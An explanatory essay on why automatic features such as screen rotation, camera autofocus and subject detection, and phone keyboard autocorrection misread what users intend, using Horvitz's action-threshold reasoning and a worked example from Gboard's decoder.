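# What misfires in everyday automation show about what users mean

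## What is a misfire, and what can it show about what someone meant?

Many everyday devices act on guesses about what people want. A phone rotates its screen when someone tilts it, a keyboard replaces one word with another, and a thermostat starts warming a house while its owner is still driving home. An automatic action like these is a misfire when it works as designed but isn't what the user wanted. The user's intent is whatever they were trying to achieve at that moment, whether or not they said it.

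Screen rotation is a familiar case. Someone lies on their side to read in bed, with the phone turned to match their face. The motion sensors correctly register that the phone is sideways relative to gravity, and the software rotates the text a quarter turn as designed, so the lines run from the reader's chin to their forehead. The developers of an alternative method called iRotate reported a survey of 513 users in their abstract in CHI 2012's *Phone Fun* (2012). Of those users, 42% got a wrong rotation several times a week or more, and 24% considered the problem very or extremely serious. The developers had some reason to find a serious problem, since they were offering a remedy, and those phones are long obsolete, but the nuisance was evidently common.

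An unwelcome result can also come from a fault, in which the device fails to register the input properly, rather than from a misfire. Some iPhone owners had this problem under iOS 26. MacRumors' *iOS 26.4 Fixes iPhone Keyboard Accuracy Bug* (2026) describes keys that appeared to respond to a quick tap but inserted no letter. BGR's *iPhone Users Are Frustrated With One iOS 26 Feature* describes a slow-motion recording in which the typist pressed "U" and the keyboard showed "U" as the pressed key, but "J" or "H" appeared in the text. Auto-correction was off on that phone, so a wrong guess about the intended word could not have been the cause. Apple's *About iOS 26 Updates* lists the fix in iOS 26.4 as "Improved keyboard accuracy when typing quickly."

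A fault in one step can also cause a bad guess in a later one. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26.4 fixes iPhone keyboard accuracy, here's how* explains that the missing letters left auto-correction to predict a word from damaged input. A user could not tell from the wrong word alone whether touch handling or auto-correction had caused it.

A user may also have no settled goal to guess. Suppose a person on a train opens a video app with ten minutes to fill and nothing in mind. If the first video bores them, this looks the same from the outside as a wrong guess about what they wanted. Neither a better sensor nor a better model of the person would have helped, because they did not yet want anything in particular. They may form a preference only in response to what appears on the screen.

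### The loop that cameras, keyboards, feeds and smart homes share

A camera's autofocus chooses which part of a scene to make sharp, usually in a fraction of a second, using cues such as a face or movement in the frame. Touches on a phone keyboard often land between two keys, so the keyboard infers the letters and words the user probably meant from where the finger fell and how common each word is. A recommendation feed selects the next few videos or posts from an enormous stock by predicting what the user will watch or click. It uses watch time as a proxy for satisfaction, meaning a measurable substitute for what matters.

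Smart homes mostly run trigger-action rules of the form "if this happens, do that", such as turning on the hall light when the front door opens after dark. Some also use automation that guesses what the owner wants. Apple's Adaptive Temperature feature, introduced with iOS 26, sets the thermostat to a preferred temperature when the owner is on the way home and saves energy when they leave for the day.

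All of these follow the same loop. The system observes a signal, which is anything it treats as evidence of intent, such as a tap, a pause, a face or a phone's location. It combines the signal with a prior, which is what it assumed was likely before this user's signal arrived. It has usually learned the prior from many other people. From the two, it guesses the user's goal with some degree of confidence, then acts, asks or does nothing. If it acts and the user reverses the action, the reversal is called an override, and the system may learn from it.

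Engineers can intervene at any point in the loop, and with screen rotation they have tried several. Some improved the signal the phone uses to decide when to rotate. Burke (2021), in *Android 12 Beta 3 and final APIs*, announced an opt-in feature for Google's Pixel phones that uses the front camera to find the user's face, and said it would help people lying on a couch or in bed. iRotate had tried much the same idea nine years earlier. Deselaers et al. (2016), in *Smart Screen Rotation Detection for Mobile Devices*, proposed also using the time and place, since a person who often reads in bed may want the same orientation there whatever their pose.

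Android 9 changed both the prior and the action. According to Android's *Rotate suggestions*, when a user switches auto-rotate off, the phone holds its current orientation, and turning it sideways brings up a small button instead of turning the screen. A silent action, one that the system takes without asking, became a suggestion that the user must accept. The designers also assumed that most phone users want the sideways view only briefly, so the software returns to upright when, for example, the user locks the phone or goes to the home screen. They called this a "natural orientation bias", which is a prior. It suits most people, but those who habitually read sideways need an extra tap every time. Google still describes the button in its help pages for current Pixel phones.

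### When to act, when to ask and when to do nothing

Replacing an automatic rotation with a button is an improvement only if pressing the button is less bother than the wrong rotations it prevents. The usual way of making that comparison goes back to *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) by Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft. His test system, LookOut, worked on top of the Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to check their calendar or schedule a meeting. The first version based this estimate on about 1,000 example messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the estimate, LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment filled in.

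The rule takes a few lines to derive. Let p be the probability that the guess is right. Let b be the benefit of acting on a right guess, and c the cost of acting on a wrong one, both compared with doing nothing, which therefore scores zero. Acting gains b with probability p and loses c with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is pb − (1 − p)c. This is above zero when

p > c/(b + c).

Horvitz does the same calculation with four utilities, one for each combination of whether the system acts and whether the user has the goal. He plots the expected values of action and inaction as two straight lines, which cross at the action threshold, the confidence a system needs before it acts without asking. Here b is the difference that acting makes when the user has the goal, and c is the difference it makes when they do not.

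Suppose that a wrong action does four times as much harm as a right one does good, so b = 1 and c = 4. The threshold for acting is then 4/5, or 0.8. A system that is right three times out of four (0.75) should not act.

The system can also ask the user first, but the interruption does some harm, a. If the user answers correctly, the system acts only when its guess was right, so asking is worth pb − a. Asking is better than doing nothing when p > a/b. Acting without asking is better than asking when the expected harm of a wrong action, (1 − p)c, is less than a, or p > 1 − a/c. With a = 0.2, these thresholds are 0.2 and 0.95.

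| Probability of being right | Value of doing nothing | Value of asking | Value of acting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | −3.50 | Do nothing |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | −1.50 | Ask |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.25 | Ask |
| 0.98 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.90 | Act |

At 0.85, acting would do some good on average, so a system that can't ask should act. But asking would do more good. When asking is little trouble, it is therefore the better choice in some cases on both sides of the old threshold of 0.8, and the system should act without asking only above 0.95.

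The result depends on how easily the user can correct a mistake. If undoing a wrong action takes one tap, and c falls from 4 to 0.25, acting is worthwhile from p = 0.2 upwards, and asking is not better at any level of confidence. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), which applies this kind of calculation to assistants that take requests in ordinary language, also holds that acting directly may be best when the user can easily correct the result. This is a fair defence of keyboards that correct words without asking, but only as long as the user notices the mistake, because a wrong word in a message already sent causes much more trouble than a tap.

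The harm done by acting wrongly or failing to help also changes from minute to minute. Horvitz points out that an unwanted calendar window does more harm to someone deep in another task, which raises the threshold for acting, and less harm on a large screen. Failing to help is worse when the user is in a hurry, which lowers the threshold. He also found that people spent longer on long messages before they wanted the calendar, so LookOut could wait in proportion to the message's length. *Vision* (2026) lists waiting and suggesting as choices alongside acting, asking and staying silent. In its example, a home assistant adjusts the lights by itself in a situation where it has repeatedly seen the user's preference, but only suggests the change when the situation is new.

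Doctors had the same structure two decades before LookOut. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two threshold probabilities of disease. A patient needs no treatment below the lower one, a test between the two, and treatment without a test above the higher one. The medical version also allows for unreliable tests, whereas the formula above for asking assumes that the user's answer is always right. People tap through prompts without reading them, and the formula overstates the value of a question that they answer carelessly.

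The formula needs values for b and c, which sensors can't measure. LookOut came with default values but let users enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. A designer who picks a threshold by feel is still choosing a ratio of harm to benefit. Requiring 90% confidence means treating the harm of a wrong action as nine times the benefit of a right one. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) gives the reverse case from medicine, in which a treatment's benefit is nine times its harm and a 10% chance of disease is enough to justify it.

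The probability needs checking as well. Suppose the system in the table reports 0.96 for guesses that are right only 80% of the time. It will act, and the average value of acting will be zero, whereas asking a question would have been worth 0.6.

Researchers still build on this framework. For example, *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces its question of what to ask users, and when, to early work that includes Horvitz's principles.

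### What people do and what they say

To estimate p, b or c, a system needs evidence about preferences, which can be revealed or stated. A revealed preference is what a person appears to want, judging by what they do. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938 to study consumers through their purchases, because nobody could measure the satisfaction that was supposed to explain them. A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked. LookOut used both. It learned which messages called for a calendar by tracking what its user did after reading them, and it took costs and thresholds from the user's settings.

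The threshold people state and the one their decisions imply can differ, even when the same people face the same decision. Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023), in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, asked postgraduate students with experience in healthcare when a doctor should start treatment for a drug-resistant form of tuberculosis. The treatment is long and can be toxic, but it is necessary if the patient has that form. The students listed the harms of treating wrongly and of failing to treat, then divided 100 points among them. The share of points given to wrong treatment is the threshold, c/(b + c). For one group of 19 students, it was 50.9%. In the same course, students also decided whether to treat a series of patients described on paper, and their decisions implied a threshold of 35.9%. A second group showed a gap of about the same size.

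The classes were small and the patients hypothetical, so the second figure is not revealed preference in the full sense. But it is hard to say which figure a machine acting on the students' behalf should use, because the points came out of discussion and reflection, while the decisions were closer to what the students would do in a clinic. Anyone who builds a feed faces the same choice with far more at stake. Economists had formal models of people who choose against their own judgement long before feeds existed, and some later models deal specifically with feeds.

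Revealed preference has a further weakness when actions are automatic. Samuelson's consumer picks one thing over another and pays for it, but the reader in bed never picked the sideways text. At most they put up with it, and the system can observe only whether they reversed the rotation.

### What an override proves

An override shows that the user rejected the result. How much it shows about what they wanted depends on how many alternatives there were. Someone who turns a screen back from sideways to upright almost certainly wanted it upright, because a phone has few orientations. Someone who deletes a word that the keyboard put in may have wanted the exact letters they typed or any other word in the language. Skipping a video shows even less about what the viewer wanted, because they may dislike the subject, have seen the video already, or have reached their stop.

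Even a rejection can be misread. A person may reverse an action that was right when it happened because they have since changed their mind. Or the software may have guessed reasonably from bad input. With the iPhone fault, a user who undid a correction was rejecting a word predicted from input that was missing a letter. A keyboard that treated every such undo as evidence about the user's vocabulary would have learned something false.

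The absence of an override proves even less. The guess may have been right, or the user may not have noticed the error, may have thought it not worth reversing, or may have tilted their head and kept reading. Someone tired of wrong rotations may turn auto-rotate off, and the phone will then record no unwanted rotations from them. Override counts are therefore a poor measure of how often a system is wrong.

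LookOut also had to handle silence, in this case from the user. If a user didn't reply when it asked whether they wanted to schedule something, it waited for a time that depended on its confidence, then displayed an apology and disappeared. Horvitz acknowledges that such a user might be busy or uninterested, and the missing reply doesn't show which. LookOut's learning had a similar problem. It labelled a message as relevant to scheduling if the user opened the calendar within a set time afterwards, so it would have mislabelled the message if the user meant to schedule a meeting but only got round to it the next morning.

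Suggestions avoid part of the problem. A tap on Android's rotate button is better evidence of intent than an automatic rotation that nobody reversed, because the user has to act. But an untapped button is as ambiguous as any other lack of response, since the user may like the page as it is or may never have seen the icon. Android highlights the icon the first few times because users might miss it.

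## Why do cameras focus on the wrong subject?

Autofocus chooses a point in the scene, then moves the lens until that point is sharp. A failure at either step leaves the subject blurred, but only the first involves guessing what the photographer wants in focus.

The first mass-produced autofocus camera, the Konica C35 AF of 1977, focused on whatever lay straight ahead, so the photographer had to choose the subject by aiming. Konica had studied why snapshots failed and found that 36% of the failures were due to poor focus, according to Fstoppers' *Autofocus Turns 50* (2026). Its camera had two small windows above the lens. It shifted the view from one until it lined up with the view from the other, then calculated the distance from the shift. If someone placed a friend at one side of the frame, the camera worked as designed but measured the distance to the wall behind them, so the wall came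 out sharp and the friend out of focus.

Modern phase detection also compares two views, but it takes both through the lens itself, and the offset between them shows how far the lens is from focus. Canon's *Selecting the AF Area*, part of the manual for the EOS R1, a professional camera, lists scenes that are difficult to focus on, including blue skies, low light and repeated patterns such as skyscraper windows. In these scenes the lens may "hunt", moving back and forth without settling. The Fujifilm X-T6, announced on 2 December 2026, has focusing pixels that respond to red and blue light as well as green. According to Pageau (2026), in *Fujifilm introduces FUJIFILM X-T6 camera*, Fujifilm claims a one-stop gain in low light over the previous model, which means that phase detection can work with half as much light, though this doesn't help if the camera has picked the wrong subject.

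### How a camera picks its subject

The photographer first tells the camera where to focus by choosing a focus area. On the Canon EOS R1, this ranges from a spot smaller than a single focus point, through groups of points and resizable zones, to the whole frame. With a small area, the photographer indicates the subject fairly precisely but has to keep the area on it, which is hard with a bird in flight. A large area is easier to use but leaves more of the choice to the camera. Even a single point can cover two things at different distances, such as, in Canon's example, a caged animal and the bars in front of it.

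When the autofocus area is wide, the camera needs an assumption about what people usually photograph. It is sensible to assume the subject is the nearest object, since more people want a picture of a friend in front of a hedge than of the hedge. But that assumption fails whenever someone shoots through leaves or a fence, so Canon's cameras weigh distance together with faces, vehicles and movement.

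Detection software, trained on large numbers of pictures, finds those faces and vehicles. The photographer can set the R1 to detect people, animals or vehicles. For people, it detects a face, head or body, and if it can't find any of these, it may follow another part of the person. The animal setting detects dogs, cats, birds, horses and people, but gives priority to animals. If the scene contains nothing of the chosen kind, the camera tracks something else.

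Cameras often detect several possible subjects, and makers use different rules to choose among them. When the whole frame is in use, OM System's cameras focus on the detected subject closest to the centre, according to *Tracking Focus on Selected Subjects (Subject Detection)*. Panasonic's *Selecting the AF Mode*, from the G9 II manual, describes a camera that can detect up to 15 people at once. The camera puts a yellow frame on the person it has picked and white frames on the others, and the photographer can touch a white frame to select that person instead. Within a face, it focuses on the eye nearer the camera. These rules are reasonable, but the person closest to the centre of a crowd may be a stranger the photographer did not mean to focus on.

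Once the photographer half-presses the shutter button in continuous focus, the camera tracks the subject by finding it again in each new image. Tracking can also fail, because the camera can lose one runner behind another and then follow the wrong one. OM System warns that the frame marking the subject may move to a different subject if the first leaves the target area or if several are in view.

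In *A way to think about Subject Detection*, a post on a photographers' forum about the Fujifilm X-H2S, morris (2023) suggests that detection only moves the focus area onto the subject, as if the photographer had pushed the joystick. The ordinary autofocus system then does the focusing. This is a user's inference from photographs, not Fujifilm's account. If he is right, the camera can correctly find a bird and still focus on something else inside the focus area.

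### What a few centimetres cost

How much harm a wrong choice does depends on depth of field, the range of distances that looks acceptably sharp. For a subject at a moderate distance, the total is approximately

2Ncu²/f²

where f is the focal length of the lens and u is the distance to the subject. N is the f-number, the focal length divided by the width of the lens opening. The remaining quantity, c, is the widest blur spot on the sensor that a viewer will still take for a point, and photographers commonly use 0.03 mm for a full-frame sensor, which is 36 mm wide.

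For a portrait taken from 2 m away with an 85 mm lens at f/1.4, the formula gives a depth of field of 2 × 1.4 × 0.03 × 2000² / 85², or about 4.6 cm, roughly half of it in front of the point of focus and half behind. A person's eyes are about 6 cm apart. If the sitter turns their head by 45 degrees, one eye is more than 4 cm further away than the other, so a camera that focuses on the near eye leaves the far one soft. Panasonic's rule about the nearer eye therefore determines which eye is sharp, and a viewer will notice the difference.

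If the camera focuses on a wall one metre behind the sitter, each point on the face spreads into a disc about 0.9 mm across on the sensor, thirty times the allowance. Software can sharpen slight blur, but for a face this blurred it can only invent plausible detail, not recover the real detail. The photographer usually can't retake the picture because the moment has gone, so a wrong guess can ruin it. The reasoning about action thresholds therefore favours letting the photographer decide. Phones are a partial exception. Their small sensors keep more of the scene sharp, and their portrait modes add the background blur in software, so some let the user move the focus afterwards.

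A photographer can also use a smaller aperture so that a wrong guess matters less. At f/8, the same portrait has about 27 cm in focus, which covers the head whichever eye the camera picks, but it needs about 33 times as much light. The forum poster morris sometimes does this with face detection to catch natural expressions, lifting the camera to face height without looking through the finder.

### Where the choice goes wrong

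Some failures are recognition errors. Canon warns that its tracking frames may appear on things that are not people, on animals that resemble the intended kind, and on objects that aren't animals at all. Panasonic gives a similar warning about its animal setting. Nikon's *New AF Subject Detection Options*, written for the Z9, says the camera may draw a border around things that look like birds, and suggests smaller focus points if this happens often. These errors presumably do happen, since the makers warn about them, but the warnings give no rates.

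In other cases the camera recognises the subject but focuses somewhere else. One reply in morris's thread describes a test with a model bird on a fence, 5 m from a Fujifilm X-H2S, at 600 mm and f/8. Bird detection moved the focus point onto the eye, but the tester had chosen the largest focus point, and the camera focused on the fence, 2 cm behind the bird's feet. Only about 3 cm was in focus, so the head was blurred. The tester recommends the smallest point for such scenes, though this is one person's trial of one camera.

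The two users disagreed about who was at fault. The tester said the camera's failure to shrink the focus area to fit the bird was a coding error or a serious design flaw, while morris thought the photographer should choose the right size. If Fujifilm did resize the area automatically, morris wanted the change to be temporary, because its cameras had failed to restore another setting after changing it automatically.

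Often nobody can tell why a camera focused on the wrong subject. RacePhotoDave (2023), posting on Canon's user forum, described photographing cars three abreast on a set-up lap at Daytona Speedway. He used vehicle tracking and a cautious shutter speed because he did not want to miss the shot, but in all seven frames the cars were blurred and the sign behind them was perfectly sharp. Another user replied that he had missed focus, since the camera would not take up a new subject until he changed the focus point. RacePhotoDave disagreed, saying the same thing had happened against the same background until he turned tracking off. A Canon representative said that anyone could only guess without the unaltered files. The cause might have been a misfire, a fault or bad aim. RacePhotoDave still thought the tracking of drivers' helmets was "FABULOUS", but he decided to switch tracking off when he could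 not risk losing a picture.

Bad aim is a weaker explanation when the camera focuses on the wrong person. In the thread *Will XT6 finally catch up to Sony, Canon and Nikon with AF*, EB-1 quotes a user who says that Fujifilm's autofocus ignores the person in front and goes "right to the random face in the back." If so, the camera recognised a face correctly, and simply focusing on the nearest thing would have worked better. Like the other forum posts, this one shows a kind of failure but isn't evidence of how common it is.

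Detection can also overrule an area that the photographer has chosen. On the EOS R1, the camera can choose a detected subject near the focus point as the main subject, even if it lies outside the point. Someone who aims at a ring held up beside a smiling face may get the face in focus instead. With whole-area tracking on, the camera also follows its subject anywhere in the frame. To keep focus inside the chosen area, the photographer has to both turn that tracking off and set subject detection to "None". A person who has placed a focus point might reasonably think they had already told the camera where to focus.

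Thom Hogan, who writes about Nikon cameras, had much the same trouble while teaching someone to use the Z6, an older model. Z System User's *We Need Subject Tracking as a Separate AF Area Mode* describes how the photographer had to press an extra button before picking a subject to track. If the camera had gone into standby, the photographer had to press it again, and meanwhile the camera tracked "what it thinks is the subject, not what you want tracked." By then, the falcons they were photographing had taken off or landed. Hogan blames the controls and insists that these cameras were never slow or bad at autofocus.

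A camera can give better results and still leave its user feeling less in control. A user in morris's thread got more sharp photographs after moving from Fujifilm's X-T3 to the X-T5. But he had been able to work around the old camera's flaws because they were predictable. With the new one, he wrote, "it always feels like it's not up to me to determine."

### What makers changed

Some camera makers now let photographers specify the kind of subject more precisely. Nikon added separate settings for birds and aeroplanes. OM System offers six classes: people, motorsports, aeroplanes, trains, birds, and dogs and cats. Choosing a class gives the camera much stronger evidence of the intended subject, because a photographer who has chosen birds probably does not want to focus on the car parked under the tree.

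The classes don't always match ordinary categories. Firmware 3.00 for Fujifilm's X-H2S added detection of insects and drones, but no separate settings for them. Users have to choose "bird" to photograph a bee and "aeroplane" to photograph a drone, according to PetaPixel's *Fujifilm X-H2S Autofocus Performance Improved in a Major Software Update*. Fujifilm says the same update improved detection of subjects that are small, backlit or looking sideways.

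A class setting also fails when the photographer forgets to change it. They may have chosen animals to photograph a heron, then turned to their daughter. This is probably why Canon's animal and vehicle settings keep people as a second choice. Canon also lets users remove classes they never need from the list, so that switching takes fewer steps.

Camera makers have also put limits on where subject detection operates. Firmware 3.00 for the Nikon Z8, described in Nikon's *Changes and Additions to Subject Detection Functions*, gives the chosen type of subject priority in manual focus as well. The photographer can let detection cover the whole frame, confine it to a large or small area, or turn it off. If several subjects of the chosen type appear, the photographer can switch between them with a button.

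The X-T6 addresses the problem of the bird on the fence with a new feature called Distance Mapping. GeekRadar's *Fujifilm’s X-T6 gives autofocus a map of the scene* (2026) reports that the feature estimates how the subject, foreground and background are arranged in depth, then builds a focus area around the detected shape. That is close to what the forum tester had asked for three years earlier. The camera can display the depth estimates as a small heat map, so a photographer can see why it treated a branch and an animal differently. But when DPReview's reviewers pointed the camera at a picture of a person on a flat phone screen, the map showed varied depth, which suggests that the feature relies partly on visual cues. Fujifilm plans to start selling the camera on 17 December, so photographers have little experience yet of how well it keeps a bird in focus behind reeds.

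None of this distinguishes one person from another, so Canon lets photographers register faces. Canon's *Everything you wanted to know about autofocus (AF)* gives a limit of 100 people, with the top ten ranked by importance. A wedding photographer could put the couple first and their parents next. The ranking helps when the photographer knows in advance who will matter, but not when a guest unexpectedly gets up to sing.

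To focus on the subject the photographer means, a camera needs a signal from the photographer at the time of the shot, and Canon has tried using gaze. The EOS 5 film camera of 1992 focused where the user looked, and three more film models had the feature by 2000. Canon's own history of the feature gives several reasons for shelving it. Accuracy varied from person to person, some users got eye strain, and slight eye movements sometimes shifted the focus. Digital cameras had meanwhile gained small joysticks for moving the focus point. Eye control returned in November 2021 on the EOS R3, and TechRadar's *I tested Canon's ingenious eye-control AF* describes it on the later R1 and R5 Mark II.

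The revived version has better hardware. According to Canon's *Eye Control AF explained*, eight infrared lights in the viewfinder illuminate the eye, up from one in the original, and a dedicated sensor works out where the eye is looking. Canon also changed how the camera uses the gaze. People's eyes wander constantly, so a camera that followed every glance would keep shifting focus. On the R3, the gaze only picks a subject when the photographer half-presses the shutter button. The camera then tracks that subject even if the photographer looks elsewhere. Canon compares selecting a subject this way to clicking with a mouse.

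The photographer has to switch the feature on and calibrate it, with separate settings for each user and each pair of glasses. In the comments under Canon Rumors' *Eye-controlled AF is coming to more EOS R cameras*, one user finds the feature distracting and unnecessary, while another calls it a game changer at weddings and other events with many people. Canon says in its history that photographers can now get focused shots "nearly 100% of the time", but gives no test results.

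### Faces that cameras missed

Differences between users were one of the main obstacles to eye control. Canon mentions eyelid thickness, eyelash length, glasses, and how far people hold the camera from their face. Its developers recruited hundreds of test users and built an artificial eyeball.

Similar differences had already caused public problems for face detection. In January 2010, TIME's *Are Face-Detection Cameras Racist?* described a Nikon Coolpix S630 that Joz Wang, a Taiwanese-American consultant, and her brother had bought for their mother. Whenever one sibling took a smiling portrait of the other, the camera displayed the message "Did someone blink?" even though nobody had. The messages stopped when Wang's brother opened his eyes so wide that he looked, in TIME's words, "bug-eyed".

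According to TIME, the camera reduced the detail of its pictures before analysing them, so an eye might be only a few pixels wide. The designers then had to choose between missing half-blinks and raising false alarms for narrow eyes. Suppose one person's open eyes are six pixels tall, another's are three, and each eye halves in height when half closed. A camera that warns at three pixels or below will catch the first person's half-blinks but also flag every picture of the second person with their eyes open. A limit of two pixels will avoid those false alarms but miss the first person's half-blinks. No single limit works for both people, but a camera that compared each face with other frames of the same face could set a limit for each person.

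Although the blink warning was only a question, it implied that something was wrong with the eyes of people like Wang's brother, who got it again and again while other users rarely saw it. Nikon said at the time that it was working on accuracy. The manual for a later model, the Coolpix L830 (copy hosted by ManualsOnline), still includes the question, along with a menu setting for the warning and a note that it may not work properly in some conditions.

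Failing to detect a face affects focus more directly, because a camera that prioritizes faces can't prioritize one it hasn't found. TIME tried two of Sony's latest compact cameras and found that they tended to miss people with dark complexions. In a widely watched video from the same period, an HP laptop's webcam followed a white shop employee around the frame but stopped whenever her black colleague came into view. HP blamed dim light, which left too little contrast for the software to find the shadows of a face. Changing the camera's settings helped when two magazines tried it. But both employees were standing in the same light, and the software needed more of it to follow the black employee than the white one.

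More varied training pictures did not fully solve the problem either. An engineer told TIME that a system given five new images might learn to recognise those five but stop recognising three it used to know. Another pointed out that varied examples don't help if the camera discards the detail it needs to tell faces from their surroundings.

These were informal trials of long-obsolete products, and the technology has changed a great deal since. Canon says its deep-learning systems can recognise a head even when the person has turned away, so the camera may still detect someone whose face it misses. Finding out whether this helps everyone equally would require testing people with a range of skin tones and eye shapes in the same light, because a list of the classes a camera can detect doesn't show how well it detects different people.

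### Recognising every player and still choosing wrongly

Even a camera that recognises every person can focus on the wrong one. If four cyclists ride past, equally large and equally close to the centre, and the photographer wants one of them, a camera with nothing else to go on picks the right one a quarter of the time. A camera that recognises each cyclist only 90% of the time does practically as well, because it almost always finds at least one, and the one it picks is right in a quarter of cases. Better recognition helps once the photographer has indicated which cyclist they want. Raising the recognition rate from 90% to 100% then raises the camera's success rate by the same amount.

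Some of Canon's newest software tries to infer which subject the photographer wants from what people are doing. Action Priority, on the EOS R1, looks for movements typical of a sport the photographer has selected, such as soccer, basketball or volleyball. When it recognises one, it switches focus to that player, even if the camera was already following somebody else or would otherwise prioritise a registered face. This is a very good assumption for a newspaper photographer who wants whoever is about to shoot the ball.

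The likely mistakes listed in Canon's manual show which cues the software relies on. The camera may switch to a player who only feints a kick, jump back and forth when several players are near the ball, or pick someone who is near the ball but doing nothing in particular. In most of these cases, it has detected the players and the ball correctly. Action Priority does not switch subjects if the photographer started tracking with a touch or with the tracking button. A parent whose child is in goal needs to start tracking the child this way before the shot, because the striker is making the movement that the camera recognizes.

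## Why do keyboards change words that were typed correctly?

A phone keyboard has better evidence of intent than a camera because the user spells out what they want. A keyboard that always kept exactly what the user typed would never spoil a correctly typed word, but people often hit the wrong keys on a touchscreen. *Neural Search Space in Gboard Decoder* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on Google's keyboard for Android phones and iPhones, cites research published in 2012 that found people get about 8–9% of letters wrong without correction. If mistakes were independent of each other, 34–38% of five-letter words would contain at least one.

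Other tests have found fewer mistakes. *Spatial model personalization in Gboard* (Sivek and Riley, 2022) mentions one in which eight volunteers chatting on a custom keyboard got 4.8% of keystrokes wrong. Even at that rate, more than a fifth of five-letter words would contain an error, so the case for some kind of correction is strong.

Ken Kocienda, the Apple engineer who wrote the first iPhone's keyboard software, says in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Kenneth Kocienda and Richard Williamson, part 2* (2017) that it corrected only taps that hit the wrong key. Someone who tapped five keys could only get a five-letter correction. The software assumed that people knew how to spell and had aimed for the right keys, but had probably missed a couple. Its purpose was to "give you what you meant rather than what you did." A keyboard built for that purpose will sometimes change what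 a person typed deliberately.

### How a keyboard scores each word

The decoder is the part of a keyboard that turns touches into words. According to Sivek and Riley, Gboard's decoder looks for the word that maximises

log p(touches | word) + log p(word | context)

The first term comes from a spatial model, which estimates how likely the observed touches would be if the user were aiming for that word. The second term, the prior, comes from a language model, which estimates how likely the word is given the words before it.

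The formula is Bayes' rule in logarithms. The probability of a word, given the touches and the context, is proportional to p(touches | word) × p(word | context). The full rule also divides by the overall probability of the touches, but this is the same for every candidate word, so dropping it doesn't change their ranking. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing which word scores highest.

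The spatial model assumes that touches meant for a key scatter around its centre in a bell curve. A touch that lands at a distance d from the centre, measured in key widths, lowers the score by

d²/(2σ²)

up to a fixed maximum. The quantity σ describes how widely the touches scatter, and Gboard used 0.55 before Sivek and Riley's experiments. Suppose someone taps the exact centre of the R key. A word with an R in that position loses nothing. A word with a T there loses 1/(2 × 0.55²), or about 1.65, because T is one key away. Since these are logarithms, the touch is about e^1.65, or five, times as likely from someone aiming for R as from someone aiming for T.

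Odds of five to one in favor of the letter the user hit are fairly weak evidence. If the language model gives the word with a T ten times the probability of the typed word in that sentence, the word with a T will score higher, even if the user's aim was perfect.

The decoder also allows for missing letters, as in "farenheit", and extra ones, as in "truely". *Mobile Keyboard Input Decoding with Finite-State Transducers* (Ouyang, Rybach and colleagues, 2017) describes how an earlier version of Gboard weighed all these possibilities. Each key press had to produce a visible result within about 20 milliseconds, and the language model had to fit in a few megabytes. The model therefore relied on short word sequences and a limited vocabulary, which people had checked by hand to remove misspellings.

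The literal input competes with the other candidates. If it isn't in the vocabulary, a simpler model scores it by its sequence of letters, so people can still enter unusual words. When the user types a space or punctuation mark, the keyboard replaces the literal input if the best alternative outscores it by some margin. By the time of Sivek and Riley's experiments, the alternative only needed a higher total score in most languages, though other conditions could rule out a correction.

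When a user swipes, sliding a finger across the letters without lifting it, the keyboard has no literal input to fall back on. "Pit", "pot" and "put" all produce a straight line from P to T, so the choice between them depends almost entirely on the language model.

### From "you're far" to "you're fat"

Ouyang and colleagues give "you're far" as an example of a phrase that a keyboard might disastrously correct. The R and T keys are next to each other, and a language model may well assign a higher probability to "fat" than to "far" after "you're".

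Suppose the user means "far" and hits the R key, but 0.3 of a key width off-centre, towards the T. The touch scores below come from the formula above. The language scores use invented probabilities of 0.2% for "far" and 0.6% for "fat" as the next word. The penalty of 2 in the last column is also invented.

| Word | Touch score | Language score | Total | Total with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| far | −0.15 | −6.21 | −6.36 | −6.36 |
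| fat | −0.81 | −5.12 | −5.93 | −7.93 |

"Fat" scores better than "far" by about 0.4, so the keyboard changes a correctly typed word into an insult. To make this less likely, Gboard adds a penalty for changing a word that is already valid. With the penalty, "far" scores better by about 1.6.

Requiring a larger margin for every correction would also keep "far" unchanged, but it would leave more of the obvious typos uncorrected. The valid-word penalty applies only when the typed word is a real word, so the keyboard can still change "tjis" to "this". But someone who means "fat" and hits R instead of T will now have to correct "far" by hand.

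The penalty is equivalent to a probability threshold for changing the word. If the scores are accurate and "far" and "fat" are the only candidates, a lead of 0.4 means a probability of about 60% that the user wanted "fat". With a penalty of 2, the keyboard makes the change only if the odds are at least e², or about 7.4 to 1, which is a probability of 88%. An engineer who chooses that penalty is treating the harm of a wrong change as 7.4 times the benefit of a right one.

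The decoder's scores measure how likely a word is, not how hurtful it would be. Kocienda jokes about this in his WIRED essay *I Invented the iPhone's Autocorrect. Sorry About That, and You're Welcome*, as copied by MacSurfer. A woman texts her husband a photograph and asks whether her dress makes her look fat, and he sends "Mooooo!" because he hits M instead of N while trying to type a long "no".

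The writer John Gruber, quoted in *iOS 13 Autocorrect Is Drunk* (2019), complained that the iPhone was replacing correctly typed dictionary words with others that made no sense in context. Apple may have set the penalty for changing a valid word too low, or the software may have had a fault, as iOS 26 later did.

Sometimes a keyboard needs the next word to detect a mistake in the last one. "Food" is a plausible first word for a sentence, but if the next word is "luck", the user probably meant "good". Earlier keyboards could not make this correction because they finalized each word when the user pressed the space bar, but Ouyang and colleagues' decoder could still revise the word afterwards.

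In a test on more than 3,000 tapped words, participants copied sentences quickly and didn't stop to fix their mistakes. Google's previous keyboard decoder got 6.31% of the words wrong and the new one got 5.78% wrong, or 5.07% when it could revise earlier words. Revision helped more with swiping, where it cut the error rate from 11.51% to 9.20%. In one sentence, the new decoder changed "a while lot" to "a whole lot". These rates include both typos that the decoder failed to fix and correct words that it spoiled, so they don't show how much each kind of error fell.

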